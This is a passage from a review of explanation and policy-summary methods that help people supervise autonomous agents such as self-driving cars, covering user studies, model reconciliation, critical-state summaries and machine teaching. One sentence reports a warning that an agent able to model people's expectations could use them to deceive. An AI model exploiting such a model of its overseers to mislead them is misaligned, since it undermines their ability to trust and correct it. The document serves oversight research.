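*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, a 2024 review, cites evidence that constant explanations can overload drivers and distract them from their main task. It recommends alerts when the car starts an automated manoeuvre, when driving conditions change substantially, when a sensor fails and when the driver has to take over. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), Shen, Yang and colleagues asked people to rate how necessary an explanation was in 1,103 driving clips. People mainly wanted one in emergencies and near-crashes.

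A system has to start explaining before a near-crash, so it needs to forecast danger. Kim and colleagues used an estimate of traffic risk to switch explanations on, and concluded that this was particularly useful when passengers felt overwhelmed with information. An estimate based on the highway car's own Q-values would repeat any mistakes in them, and could leave the display blank in the leftmost lane. A separate calculation from the truck's distance and speed would not repeat those mistakes.

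What the passenger is doing also matters. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) gave 41 people rides in virtual reality, during which they watched the road, did a phone task with regular breaks or watched a video. The car followed either a rule to speak at every event or a more selective one. Under the selective rule, it spoke at once about an approaching emergency vehicle and waited 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time. It said nothing about a mild slowdown, or about a pedestrian and a work zone that passengers could see for themselves.

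The selective rule cut ratings of interruption from 3.71 to 2.14 on a seven-point scale and raised ratings of how appropriate the communication was from 4.50 to 5.09. Trust was nearly the same, at 4.95 and 4.96. Passengers found delayed messages about as useful as immediate ones, but they rated silence as less useful than speech in all three cases. One said silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." People who initially trusted automated vehicles more were much happier with the selective rule.

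The fall in interruption is large enough to be convincing, but the gain in appropriateness is less certain. Passengers heard the same recording for the emergency vehicle at the same moment under both rules, yet rated it as more of an interruption under the selective rule (2.46 against 1.90). A gap of that size can evidently arise without any difference in the message, and the gain in appropriateness was about as big. That gain was also no longer significant when participants rated each set of rides as a whole. The researchers had fixed the six decisions in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that software could make them well.

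Leaving visible events unexplained is riskier for a supervisor than for a passenger. A driver supervising the car can see a slow truck ahead without help, but still doesn't know whether the car will brake.

### The smallest change to the user's model

Researchers in automated planning use a method called model reconciliation to decide how much an agent should explain. They assume that a person finds a plan puzzling because their model of the task differs from the agent's. The agent therefore corrects the person's model only as much as needed for the plan to make sense to them.

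A model here lists the available actions with their costs, the conditions that each requires and the effects that it has, along with facts about the starting situation. Let M_R be the robot's model, M_H the user's idea of it, and π the robot's plan, which is the cheapest one under M_R. An explanation E is a set of changes that bring M_H closer to M_R. It is complete when the robot's plan is also the cheapest under the corrected model:

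cost(π, M_H + E) = lowest cost of any plan under M_H + E

A minimal complete explanation is the smallest E that achieves this. A program can find it by starting from the user's model, trying corrections one at a time and then in combination, and working out after each attempt which plan the user would expect.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot that has to photograph something in a damaged building. Its human commander has an old map and expects it to take a corridor that rubble now blocks. The robot's best route runs through a gap where walls have collapsed. It can justify this route with three corrections to the map, two that open passages and one that closes the corridor, without mentioning any other damage.

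The method assumes that the agent has an accurate model of the user's beliefs, and that the user, like the agent, always finds the optimal plan. It also works best when the agent's own model is right, because its corrections come from that model. If the highway car's model wrongly treats accelerating in the leftmost lane as safe, the program will pass this error on to the driver as a correction. The driver would then predict the car's behaviour accurately, but might no longer see the acceleration as a reason to grab the wheel. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may also have no explicit model of this kind to compare with the user's.

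### Spreading the explanation over the plan

Even a minimal explanation may be more than a busy person can absorb at once. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) split the explanation into parts and give each part shortly before the action that would seem odd without it.

The parts of an explanation can depend on one another. Suppose a car leaves the motorway, charges its battery in a village and then drives on. It first tells the passenger that there is a traffic jam ahead, so leaving the motorway makes sense. Later it mentions that the battery is low. The passenger remembers a charging point at the last motorway services and wonders why the car didn't stop there. That charger is broken, and the car should have said so earlier.

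Zakershahrak and colleagues developed three versions of their method, which treat the past differently:

- **Matching the plan so far.** After each part, the plan that the user expects must agree with the robot's from the very first step up to the present one. To guarantee this, the program works backwards from the robot's full model and looks for the largest set of facts that it can hold back without any of them later undermining a step that the user has already accepted. In the example, it would mention the broken charger together with the traffic jam.
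- **Matching the next action.** Only the coming action has to make sense. This version assumes that someone with a demanding job won't go back over what the robot did earlier.
- **Matching any equally good plan.** The user may see several plans as equally cheap, and the robot explains itself only if none of them starts the way its own does. The program finds the cheapest plan under the user's model, then the cheapest one that begins with the robot's actions. If the two cost the same, the robot needn't say anything.

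The backward search is slow, so in practice the researchers search forwards and backtrack whenever a later part of the explanation spoils an earlier one. The program therefore has to prepare all the parts before the robot sets off, even though the user receives them along the way. If the situation changes during the journey, the prepared explanations may no longer fit.

They tested the methods on people who supervised a simulated Mars rover. The introduction given to participants left out several facts, including that the rover had limited storage and had to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable while solving spatial puzzles to keep them busy. Two of the actions were random and didn't belong in the plan. Some participants received the whole explanation at the start, some received it in randomly divided parts, and the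 rest received one of the three online versions. They recruited 150 people and analysed 94 valid responses.

| Explanation | Correct judgements | Actions questioned (2 were random) |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Divided at random | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Matching the plan so far | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Matching the next action | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Matching any equally good plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

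The online versions did significantly better than the other two methods on both measures (p < 0.001) and did not differ significantly from each other. Dividing the explanations randomly was worse than giving them all at the start, so small portions help only if they arrive when the user needs them. On the NASA Task Load Index, the workload questionnaire that Anderson and colleagues also used, overall ratings were better for the online versions (p = 0.0068), although the researchers had expected explanations during the task to add to time pressure.

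For safety, how the researchers selected valid responses matters more than these averages. They discarded people who had failed to identify the two random actions. The remaining participants had caught both, so the online explanations mainly reduced how often they mistook sensible actions for faulty ones. It is unclear whether these explanations also help people notice faulty actions, but each group began with 30 people and lost between 10 and 12, so the online explanations seem to have made little difference to how many people missed an error.

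### Acting as the user expects

An agent can avoid some explanations by doing what the user expects. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe a choice between conforming to people's expectations and changing them. They warn that an agent able to model those expectations could also use them to deceive.

Chakraborti and colleagues let the robot weigh the two against each other. It picks the plan π and explanation E that minimise

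|E| + α × [cost(π) − cost of the robot's best plan]

where |E| is the number of corrections and α sets how much the robot minds taking a worse plan. In the damaged building, a robot with a low α clears some rubble and follows a route close to the one its commander expected. It then has to explain only that the corridor is blocked. With a higher α it takes its own best route and gives all three corrections.

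In their experiments, more predictable plans had higher costs. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully predictable plans had an average cost of 16 and needed none. If these averages described a single task, the robot would choose the predictable plan for α below about 0.13, the compromise up to 0.5 and its own best plan above that.

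Twenty-seven people then played the commander in a game. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best available, and lost 20 for a wrong answer and 5 for each explanation they requested. They asked for explanations much less often when the route was predictable, but still about a third of the time, even though it was the best route on their own map. A compromise route shortens the explanation, but people asked for an explanation about as often as they did for the robot's best route, since both routes looked wrong to them.

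The formula counts only the robot's costs and ignores how hard a plan or an explanation is for a person to follow. Computing time is also an obstacle in a moving vehicle. On the test problems, the search took between 1 and 45 seconds when there were two differences between the models, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when there were ten. Predictable behaviour can also be unsafe, since the user may expect a particular plan only because they don't know about some hazard.

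### What attention to an explanation costs

Paleja and colleagues followed their quiz with an experiment in which 30 people worked with the Minecraft agent. The agent gathered materials and the person built a house, as fast as possible. The experiment used the same three displays as the quiz. Everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how long they took to build a house alone.

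Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display included the agent's guesses about what the experts were doing as well as its own decision rules. The decision trees, the only display that had improved projecting in the quiz, made neither group significantly faster. Participants still rated the agent with the trees as more intelligent than the one without explanations, although both were the same program.

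The researchers suggest that the agent already behaved much as experts expected, so reading about it took them more time than it saved. But the groups were small, and the researchers formed them only after noticing two clusters in the building times. Speed is also an incomplete measure of how well someone supervises an agent. A builder who stops to read the tree may be better prepared if the agent goes wrong, but this agent was reliable throughout, so the study could not test that.

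Explanations have a similar drawback for drivers who have to watch for hazards. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang found that 39 drivers in a simulator preferred to receive more information, but that it might slow their responses to dangers on the road. Du and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which drivers felt most positive about messages that gave only the reason for the car's action, but drove most safely when the messages gave both the action and the reason.

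A system that adapts to its user's tastes could make this worse. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* tested such systems in 2025 on people navigating a simulated environment with an agent's suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants took more steps to reach their goal and were worse at spotting the wrong suggestions when the system chose explanations purely by preference than when it balanced preference with performance.

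## Choosing critical states to show before deployment

A driver who studies a self-driving car before setting off can concentrate on it without having to watch the road. But full recordings of its driving would take too long to watch, and most of the footage is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a car stuck in traffic for an hour, and warn that viewers may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. A statistic such as a million miles without an accident is quicker to take in, but it doesn't show which situations the car still can't handle.

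In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) propose showing people what the policy does in its critical states. These are the states where its choice of action matters most, so seeing a handful of them might teach a driver most of what they need to know.

### Two definitions of a critical state

Huang and colleagues offer one definition based on the policy's probabilities and another based on its Q-values. The probability version uses entropy, H, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A state is critical when the entropy is below a threshold t:

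H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s) < t

In the Q-value version, a state is critical when the best action is worth much more than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a) > t

Here |A| is the number of actions. The average is the agent's expected return if it chooses one action uniformly at random and then follows its policy.

Suppose the car can brake, change lane, hold its speed or accelerate. On an open road, its Q-values for these actions are 9.8, 9.7, 9.9 and 9.6. The average is 9.75, so the best action beats it by only 0.15. When the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the Q-values are 8, 1, 0 and −1. The average is now 2, and the best action beats it by 6. With a threshold of 3, only the emergency counts as critical.

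Entropy can separate the open road from the emergency only if the policy has learned to act randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward that randomness. On the open road, the policy gets the most reward by holding its speed every time, even though the advantage is tiny. Its entropy would be zero there, as in the emergency, so every state could count as critical.

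Huang and colleagues therefore use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The policy learns to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

where t now counts time steps and α sets how much the randomness is worth. On the open road, random choices cost almost nothing and earn the bonus. In the emergency, they would lose far more than the bonus could repay. If α is 1 and the Q-values stay fixed, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q (for entropy measured with natural logarithms). On the open road, this gives probabilities of 26%, 24%, 29% and 21%, and an entropy of 1.99 bits out of a possible 2. In the emergency, the car brakes 99.9% of the time and the entropy is 0.02 bits.

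Huang and colleagues found the Q-value version more reliable in practice, because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment to collect the bonus. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands, a policy can vary its commands randomly above the cap and still turn the wheel equally far every time.

Low entropy also shows only that the policy has settled on an action. A car that has not learned whether to brake or swerve might do each half the time. The state would then have high entropy and look unimportant, even if one of the choices is fatal. *CARL* (2025), a training method for language-model agents, instead treats states with higher entropy as critical, because several actions seem plausible at the decisions that matter most.

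### Best action against average, worst or second best

Amir and Amir's program, HIGHLIGHTS, scores a state by the difference between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

*I Don't Think So* (2021), which compares pairs of agents, adopts a variant from Huber and colleagues that subtracts the second-best Q-value instead. The three scores agree about the open road and the hard-braking emergency, but not about two other invented situations:

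| Situation | Q-values (brake, change lane, hold speed, accelerate) | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 9.8, 9.7, 9.9, 9.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Only braking avoids a crash | 8, 1, 0, −1 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Braking and changing lane both avoid a crash | 8, 8, −1, −1 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Only changing lane causes a crash | 8, −1, 8, 8 | 2.25 | 9 | 0 |

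Subtracting the worst value gives the last three situations the same score, although a car driving normally with another vehicle alongside is in much less danger than one with a single way out. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their score may make little sense when there are many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. Subtracting the second-best value gives an emergency with two good escapes a lower importance score than an open road.

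The average works best in these cases, but it changes with how the designer divides up the actions. If the car had ten levels of acceleration, each worth −1, the score for the hard-braking emergency would rise from 6 to about 8, though the danger would be the same.

### From recorded driving to a short summary

Huang and colleagues ran each of their driving policies for 10,000 time steps, scored how critical each state was, and kept the top 10%. Many of these 1,000 states would have looked nearly identical, so the researchers clustered them into ten groups, measuring similarity by the output of the last hidden layer of the policy's network. They then showed viewers what the policy did in the most critical state from each group.

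This grouping saves time, but it can hide a distinction that the network has not learned to make. If the network represents a scene with a truck in the leftmost lane much like a scene with a truck in any other lane, the two scenes may end up in the same group, and the viewer will see only one of them.

HIGHLIGHTS makes video clips, since a single frame reveals little about what the agent is doing. As the agent plays, the program scores each new state for importance. If the score is higher than the lowest in the summary, the program replaces the lowest-scoring clip with one of the new state. In Amir and Amir's experiments, it processed 50 games and kept five clips, each 40 steps long, including ten steps after the important state.

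A summary built this way can fill up with similar scenes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar one in the summary. Suppose a full summary contains a near-collision with a truck, which scores 9, and a difficult merge, which scores 4. If another near-collision with a truck scores 8, the basic program would replace the merge with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare it with the first near-collision and leave the summary unchanged because the new scene scores lower.

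Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pacman agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, 40 people chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or the first five clips of the agent's play. The advantage over random clips was significant overall, but when each pair of agents was analyzed separately, it was significant only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The opening clips misled participants who compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on.

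In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS only in the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Participants often explained their choice in that comparison by pointing to a clip of a ghost catching the weaker agent, so that one failure may account for much of the improvement.

People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether a summary had helped them. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly made people more accurate than random clips did in only one comparison, and it made them no more confident there. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

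HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard baseline. For example, *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it in a user study of written summaries. Other methods choose examples by predicting what a viewer will learn from them.

### Common, rare, good and bad moments

Critical states come from the extremes of a policy's behaviour. Milani and colleagues consider them useful where the stakes are high, but note that they don't show how the agent's behaviours fit together. A driver could see a self-driving car brake for ten hazards and still not know that it spends most of its time in the leftmost lane.

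Sequeira and Gervasio select moments by a wider set of criteria, which they call interestingness elements:

- **Frequency** picks out the states that the agent visited most or least often.
- **Execution certainty** picks out states where the agent nearly always took the same action, or where it spread its choices widely. The measure is the entropy of its past actions divided by the highest possible entropy.
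- **Transition value** compares the value of a state, meaning its highest Q-value, with the values of the states that can follow. A local maximum is worth at least as much as all of them, and a local minimum no more than any of them.
- **Sequences** follow the agent from a local minimum to a local maximum, to show how it gets out of trouble.

Sequeira and Gervasio tried these on the video game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on floating logs. One agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. Another detected cars from so far away that it became too cautious and averaged level 2. A third was trained with a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, instead of the usual 200. It never entered the river or got past the first level.

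The researchers recruited 82 people, who thought they were watching human players, and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary and rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers compared the pattern of average ratings across the three agents with the levels the agents had reached and the lives they had lost. They measured the difference as a divergence from 0, when the patterns matched, to 1, the largest possible mismatch.

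| Moments shown | Divergence for level | Divergence for needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| One of each of the six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
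| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people. The results for frequency and transition value support this well, since showing both extremes of each measure gave a more balanced picture than showing either one alone. Certainty is an exception. Clips of moments when the agents were certain conveyed their relative ability better overall than a mix of certain and uncertain moments, but were much less informative about where the agents spent their time. For the overcautious agent, the divergence on that question was 0.70 with certain moments alone and 0.14 with both kinds. Participants were least confident with the summary that contained one clip of each type, and the researchers think so much variety confused them.

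No summary helped participants understand the agent that avoided the river. They thought it needed practice everywhere, when its real problem was with jumping onto the logs. However, the researchers scored this question by counting deaths in each part of the game, and an agent that never enters the river can't die there, so correctly answering "the river" would have made the score worse.

### When to take control

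Huang and colleagues expect a user to look at a policy's critical states first to decide whether to use the policy, and then to learn when to watch it closely. In their example, a car's critical states include a red light, a pedestrian on a crossing and an empty crossing. One person sees that the car would stop at an empty crossing and refuses to ride in it. Another accepts the car but notices that its critical states don't include a pedestrian who crosses the road elsewhere, and gets ready to take over if that happens.

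The researchers assume that the user is an expert at the task, and has approved everything that the policy did in the states it treats as critical. During the drive, any state then falls into one of three cases:

| User considers the state critical | Policy treats it as critical | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the policy in control, since its choice hardly matters |
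| Yes | Yes | Leave it in control, since the user has already approved what it does there |
| Yes | No | Take control, since the policy doesn't treat the choice as important |

A user who had not seen the critical states could not tell the last two cases apart, and so would intervene too often or too rarely.

The step most likely to fail is working out which row applies. In the driving study, viewers saw ten of the thousand states the program had kept. A dangerous scene could be missing because the policy doesn't treat it as critical, or because another scene from its group scored higher. The user also has to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to one they approved. A driver who saw the car brake correctly for a truck in the second lane might reasonably trust it to do the same in the leftmost lane, where it accelerates instead.

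A state can also have a low score even though the policy handles it well. The Q-value definition is based on one random action, after which the policy resumes. A car that corrects its mistakes quickly might lose little from a single wrong action in a state that any driver would call critical. A person following the rule would then take over needlessly.

### Planted errors in Pong

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to faulty critical states using the video game Pong. They made up the sets of critical states themselves so that each contained at most one kind of error. They split 72 participants, recruited online, into six groups. One group saw a correct set. Four groups each saw a different flawed set: one had a wrong action, one was missing a critical state, and two included a state where the action didn't really matter. The last group saw no states and learned only that the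 policy won 95% of its games.

Participants then looked at six scenes from the game and said whether they would take control in each. Two of the scenes had been classed as critical beforehand because the ball had almost reached the policy's side.

Compared with people who saw the correct set, those who saw a set containing a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for all three). They also chose to take control more often in one of the critical scenes (p = 0.05) and in one that was only slightly critical (p < 0.01).

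A missing critical state did not lower the ratings. Participants who saw a set with a missing or an unnecessary state took control more often in the critical scenes, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The researchers suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. The groups, of about twelve people each, were also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

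Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still chose to take control in a critical scene, although the policy had acted correctly in similar ones. Under the three-case argument, we would expect them to leave the policy in control. They tended to take control less often than people who knew only the 95% statistic, but this too was only a trend.

### Two driving policies

The main study used policies trained to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. Policy A trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once every 700 time steps, while Policy B trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed once every 640. Their crash rates were similar, but B failed in a few simple situations that A could handle.

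Each of 60 participants learned about both policies in one of three ways: by seeing what each policy did in ten critical states, by seeing what it did in randomly chosen states, or by watching a one-minute recording. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in each of nine scenes, seven of them critical. Huang and colleagues counted trust as appropriate if people trusted policy A more than policy B.

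The takeover ratings are the best evidence for the method. Across the seven critical scenes combined, the difference between people's ratings of the two policies depended on how they had learned about them (p = 0.005). People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups rated the two policies significantly differently.

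Trust ratings showed the same pattern, but the evidence was weaker. The corresponding effect had a p-value of 0.1, and follow-up tests found no significant preference for A. However, the group who had seen the critical states, the only one able to judge them, agreed significantly more with A's choice of states than with B's (p = 0.01).

People who had seen critical states were also less likely than the other two groups to take control from either policy, and how people had learned about the policies had a significant overall effect (p = 0.006). This could mean that they interrupted A needlessly less often, but also that they left B in control just before it failed. The published tests combine all seven scenes, so they don't show whether people took over in the scenes that B couldn't handle.

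B's faults were also fairly easy to see, because its summary included states that the policy wrongly treated as critical and its scenes were simpler on average than A's. The study therefore shows that people can learn from visible oddities in a summary, but it provides much less evidence about whether they notice when a danger is missing from one.

### Dangers that never reach the summary

If the highway car accelerated towards a truck in the leftmost lane, its Q-values would determine whether the scene could appear in the summary. They might be 8 for accelerating, −1 for braking, 0 for changing lane and 1 for holding its speed. The gap would be 6, so the scene could appear with an obviously wrong action, the kind of error that people noticed in Pong. But if the Q-values were 9.9 for accelerating and 9.8, 9.7 and 9.6 for the other actions, the gap would be 0.15, the same as on the open road,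 and the scene would never appear. A driver could then discover the fault only by noticing that no scene showed a truck in that lane.

People are bad at noticing such gaps. In the psychology study *Fault Trees*, students and experienced garage mechanics judged diagrams of why a car might fail to start, and both groups were largely insensitive to causes the diagrams left out. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by omissions but still didn't fully allow for them. Expertise should therefore help someone check a policy summary, but even experts probably can't be relied on to notice what is missing.

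*Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* explains that noticing an absence takes an extra step of reasoning, because a person has to assume that they would have detected the thing if it had been there. A summary of ten scenes rarely justifies that assumption. Writing down the main hazards before watching would give the driver a list of scenes to look for instead of a vague sense that the summary is complete, but the driver would still need another way to check the ones that didn't appear.

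Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, checked how well a policy's own scores identify important moments. They measured what they call true criticality by running simulations in which random actions replaced the policy's choices for n steps:

c(t, n) = E[reward when following the policy] − E[reward when the next n actions are random]

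They compared this with scores like the one in HIGHLIGHTS. For agents trained with Q-values, they subtracted the lowest Q-value from the highest, and for agents that output probabilities, they did the same with log probabilities. These scores were only weakly and noisily related to true criticality. One Pong agent won nearly every point, yet its network appeared to underestimate the importance of some situations.

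Huang and colleagues left open whether to trust a policy that performs well but has the wrong critical states. They suspected not, because such a policy may fail in unfamiliar situations. The Pong agent shows that a policy can play very well, at least in familiar conditions, even when its scores are unreliable. Frost and colleagues add that even the most informative examples from training conditions may reveal little about behaviour outside them.

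Grushin and colleagues also looked at the moments just before an agent died in 100 games of Beamrider, a shooting game. For the agent with Q-values, 22% of these moments had scores in the top 5% of all moments; for the agent with probabilities, 47% did. Both are far above the 5% expected by chance, so the scores help direct attention. But someone who inspected only the top 5% would have missed more than half of these moments for each agent, and a summary of five or ten scenes shows much less than the top 5%.

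Measuring true criticality doesn't fully solve the problem, because it still uses the policy's own behaviour as the standard. If the car is already accelerating into a truck, random actions can hardly do worse and may even avoid the crash, so the measured criticality would be close to zero or negative. A negative value would be a valuable warning that the policy is doing worse than chance, but a program that shows only the states with the highest values would leave that state out.

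Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents, so that a weak agent's scores don't alone determine what people see. An agent that had learned to brake in the leftmost lane could then flag the truck scene, and the summary would show what the faulty car does there. This would fail if none of the agents had learned to brake there, which is likely if they all trained on the same roads with too few trucks in that lane.

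## Choosing examples by modelling how the viewer learns

Importance scores come from the agent's own values, so a summary based on them can omit a danger that those values don't reflect. A program can instead look for moments that the viewer would predict wrongly. Someone who has watched the highway car brake for trucks in three lanes will probably expect it to brake in the fourth, so they would learn more from a clip of it accelerating there than from another clip of it braking. To find such clips, the program needs a model of how people learn from examples.

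Researchers call this approach machine teaching. The teacher already knows a rule and chooses examples that will lead a learner to it, whereas in machine learning a program works out the rule from examples. Here the teacher is a program that can run the agent's policy, and the learner is the person who needs to predict what the agent will do.

### How much a good choice of examples can save

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate how choosing examples can reduce the number a learner needs. Their learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1. For the car, the threshold could be the gap at which it starts to brake, between 0 and 100 metres. A driver who watched clips with random gaps would need about a thousand to locate it to within 10 centimetres. A driver who chose the gaps could halve the remaining range with each clip and finish in about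 ten. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to show only two clips, one in which the car just brakes and one with a gap a few centimetres longer, in which it doesn't.

The two clips work only if the driver assumes that there is a single threshold. Zhu and colleagues give another case in which the best examples depend on how the learner learns. The learner has to find the slope of a line through the origin. One point on the line is enough for a learner who draws the line through it. A learner whose method pulls every estimate towards zero will get the wrong slope from the same point, so the teacher has to move the point off the line to compensate.

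Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the task of choosing a summary as

choose D to maximise ρ( π̂(D, M), π ), where D contains k examples

Here M is the assumed way the viewer learns, π̂(D, M) is the policy such a viewer would expect after seeing the examples, and ρ measures how closely this matches the agent's real policy, π. If ρ is the share of states in which the two policies agree, the program's objective is Qian and Unhelkar's measure of a user's knowledge, K. As with K, a designer concerned about safety would weight the states by how much is at stake in each.

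### Copying actions or inferring a goal

Lage and colleagues compare two models of the viewer. Under imitation learning, people remember what the agent did and expect it to do the same in similar states. A driver who saw the car brake 30 metres behind a truck will expect it to brake at 25 metres. Under inverse reinforcement learning, people work out which rewards would explain the agent's behaviour, then imagine what an agent with those rewards would do in a new situation. A driver who concludes that the car avoids collisions will expect it to steer around a fallen tree, even if no clip showed one.

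Imitators need examples from states similar to those in which they will have to predict the agent's actions. People who infer rewards learn most from examples in which the agent has to give up one thing for another, because the choice shows how much each is worth to it.

Lage and colleagues built summaries for each kind of viewer and tested them on simulated learners and on 147 people. In one task, an agent used six measurements to choose between two HIV drugs for a simulated patient. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs. In the other task, an agent moved across a grid of coloured tiles with different rewards. Participants predicted nine actions while the summary stayed on the screen.

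| Task | Summary designed for | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward inferrer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment (chance: 25%) | Imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Reward inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Coloured grid (chance: 20%) | Imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Coloured grid | Reward inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

The simulated learners did far worse with a summary designed for the other kind of learner. In the HIV task, 78% of people described some form of imitation and only one described anything like inferring rewards. They showed the same pattern as the simulated learners, doing significantly better with the summary designed for imitators (p < 0.001).

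On the grid, 27% of people described inferring rewards, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference there. The 20 people who described inferring rewards got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation. However, people who had worked out the rewards were also better able to describe them, so this doesn't prove that the style of reasoning made people more accurate.

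People also paid attention to things the models left out. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to the colours of the tiles. A viewer of the highway clips might similarly ignore the lane markings and take a clip of the car accelerating in the leftmost lane as evidence that it accelerates towards trucks everywhere.

### How one example changes a belief

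A program can represent a person's mental model as a list of policies that the person thinks the agent might have, with a probability for each. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities after the person sees the agent take action a in state s:

new b(πᵢ) = πᵢ(a|s) b(πᵢ) / Σⱼ πⱼ(a|s) b(πⱼ)

Here b(πᵢ) is the person's belief in policy i, and πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that this policy would produce the observed action. After seeing the action, the person believes more strongly in the policies that made it likely and less strongly in the others.

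Suppose that a driver has three hypotheses about the car and then watches it accelerate towards a slow truck in the leftmost lane. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Driver's hypothesis | Belief before | Probability of accelerating here | Belief after | Belief after, if comprehension is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes behind trucks in every lane | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Only accelerates in the leftmost lane | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
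| Usually changes lane behind a truck | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Multiplying each belief by the probability next to it gives 0.06, 0.27 and 0.02, which add up to 0.35. The second hypothesis accounts for 0.27 of that total, so the driver's belief in it rises from 0.30 to 0.77.

People don't always understand what they see. Qian and Unhelkar used this kind of update in an earlier program, AI Teacher. In a later one, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, add a probability of comprehension, p:

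belief after the example = p × (updated belief) + (1 − p) × (old belief)

If the driver has a 50% chance of understanding the clip, the estimate for the second hypothesis is halfway between 0.77 and 0.30, or 0.54. Showing another similar clip would raise the estimate to 0.72, so some repetition is worthwhile.

The program can calculate the effect of every available clip before showing any of them. Suppose another clip shows the car braking for a truck in the second lane, and the three hypotheses give this a probability of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The driver's belief in the correct hypothesis would rise only from 0.30 to 0.33, because the first two hypotheses give the braking the same probability. The program would therefore choose the clip from the leftmost lane, regardless of the car's Q-values there.

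Nobody has to know about the fault in advance, since the program can put the car's actual policy on the list, faults included. But it can only show the fault if its recordings or simulator include a truck in that lane. The driver also has to consider such a policy possible. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero, so a driver who can't imagine a car that drives badly in just one lane might dismiss the clip as a glitch.

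### How one route rules out possible rewards

A short list of hypotheses rarely covers all the rewards a viewer might infer, because rewards could take any value. Researchers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features and that the viewer knows the features but not their weights. Each demonstration then rules out some possible weights.

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that delivers packages across ground with patches of mud. In a simplified version, the robot loses 1 point for every step and 3 for every patch of mud it crosses, but the viewer doesn't know the penalty for mud. If the viewer sees the robot take two extra steps to avoid a patch, and assumes it always takes the best route, they can infer that the penalty is at least 2 points.

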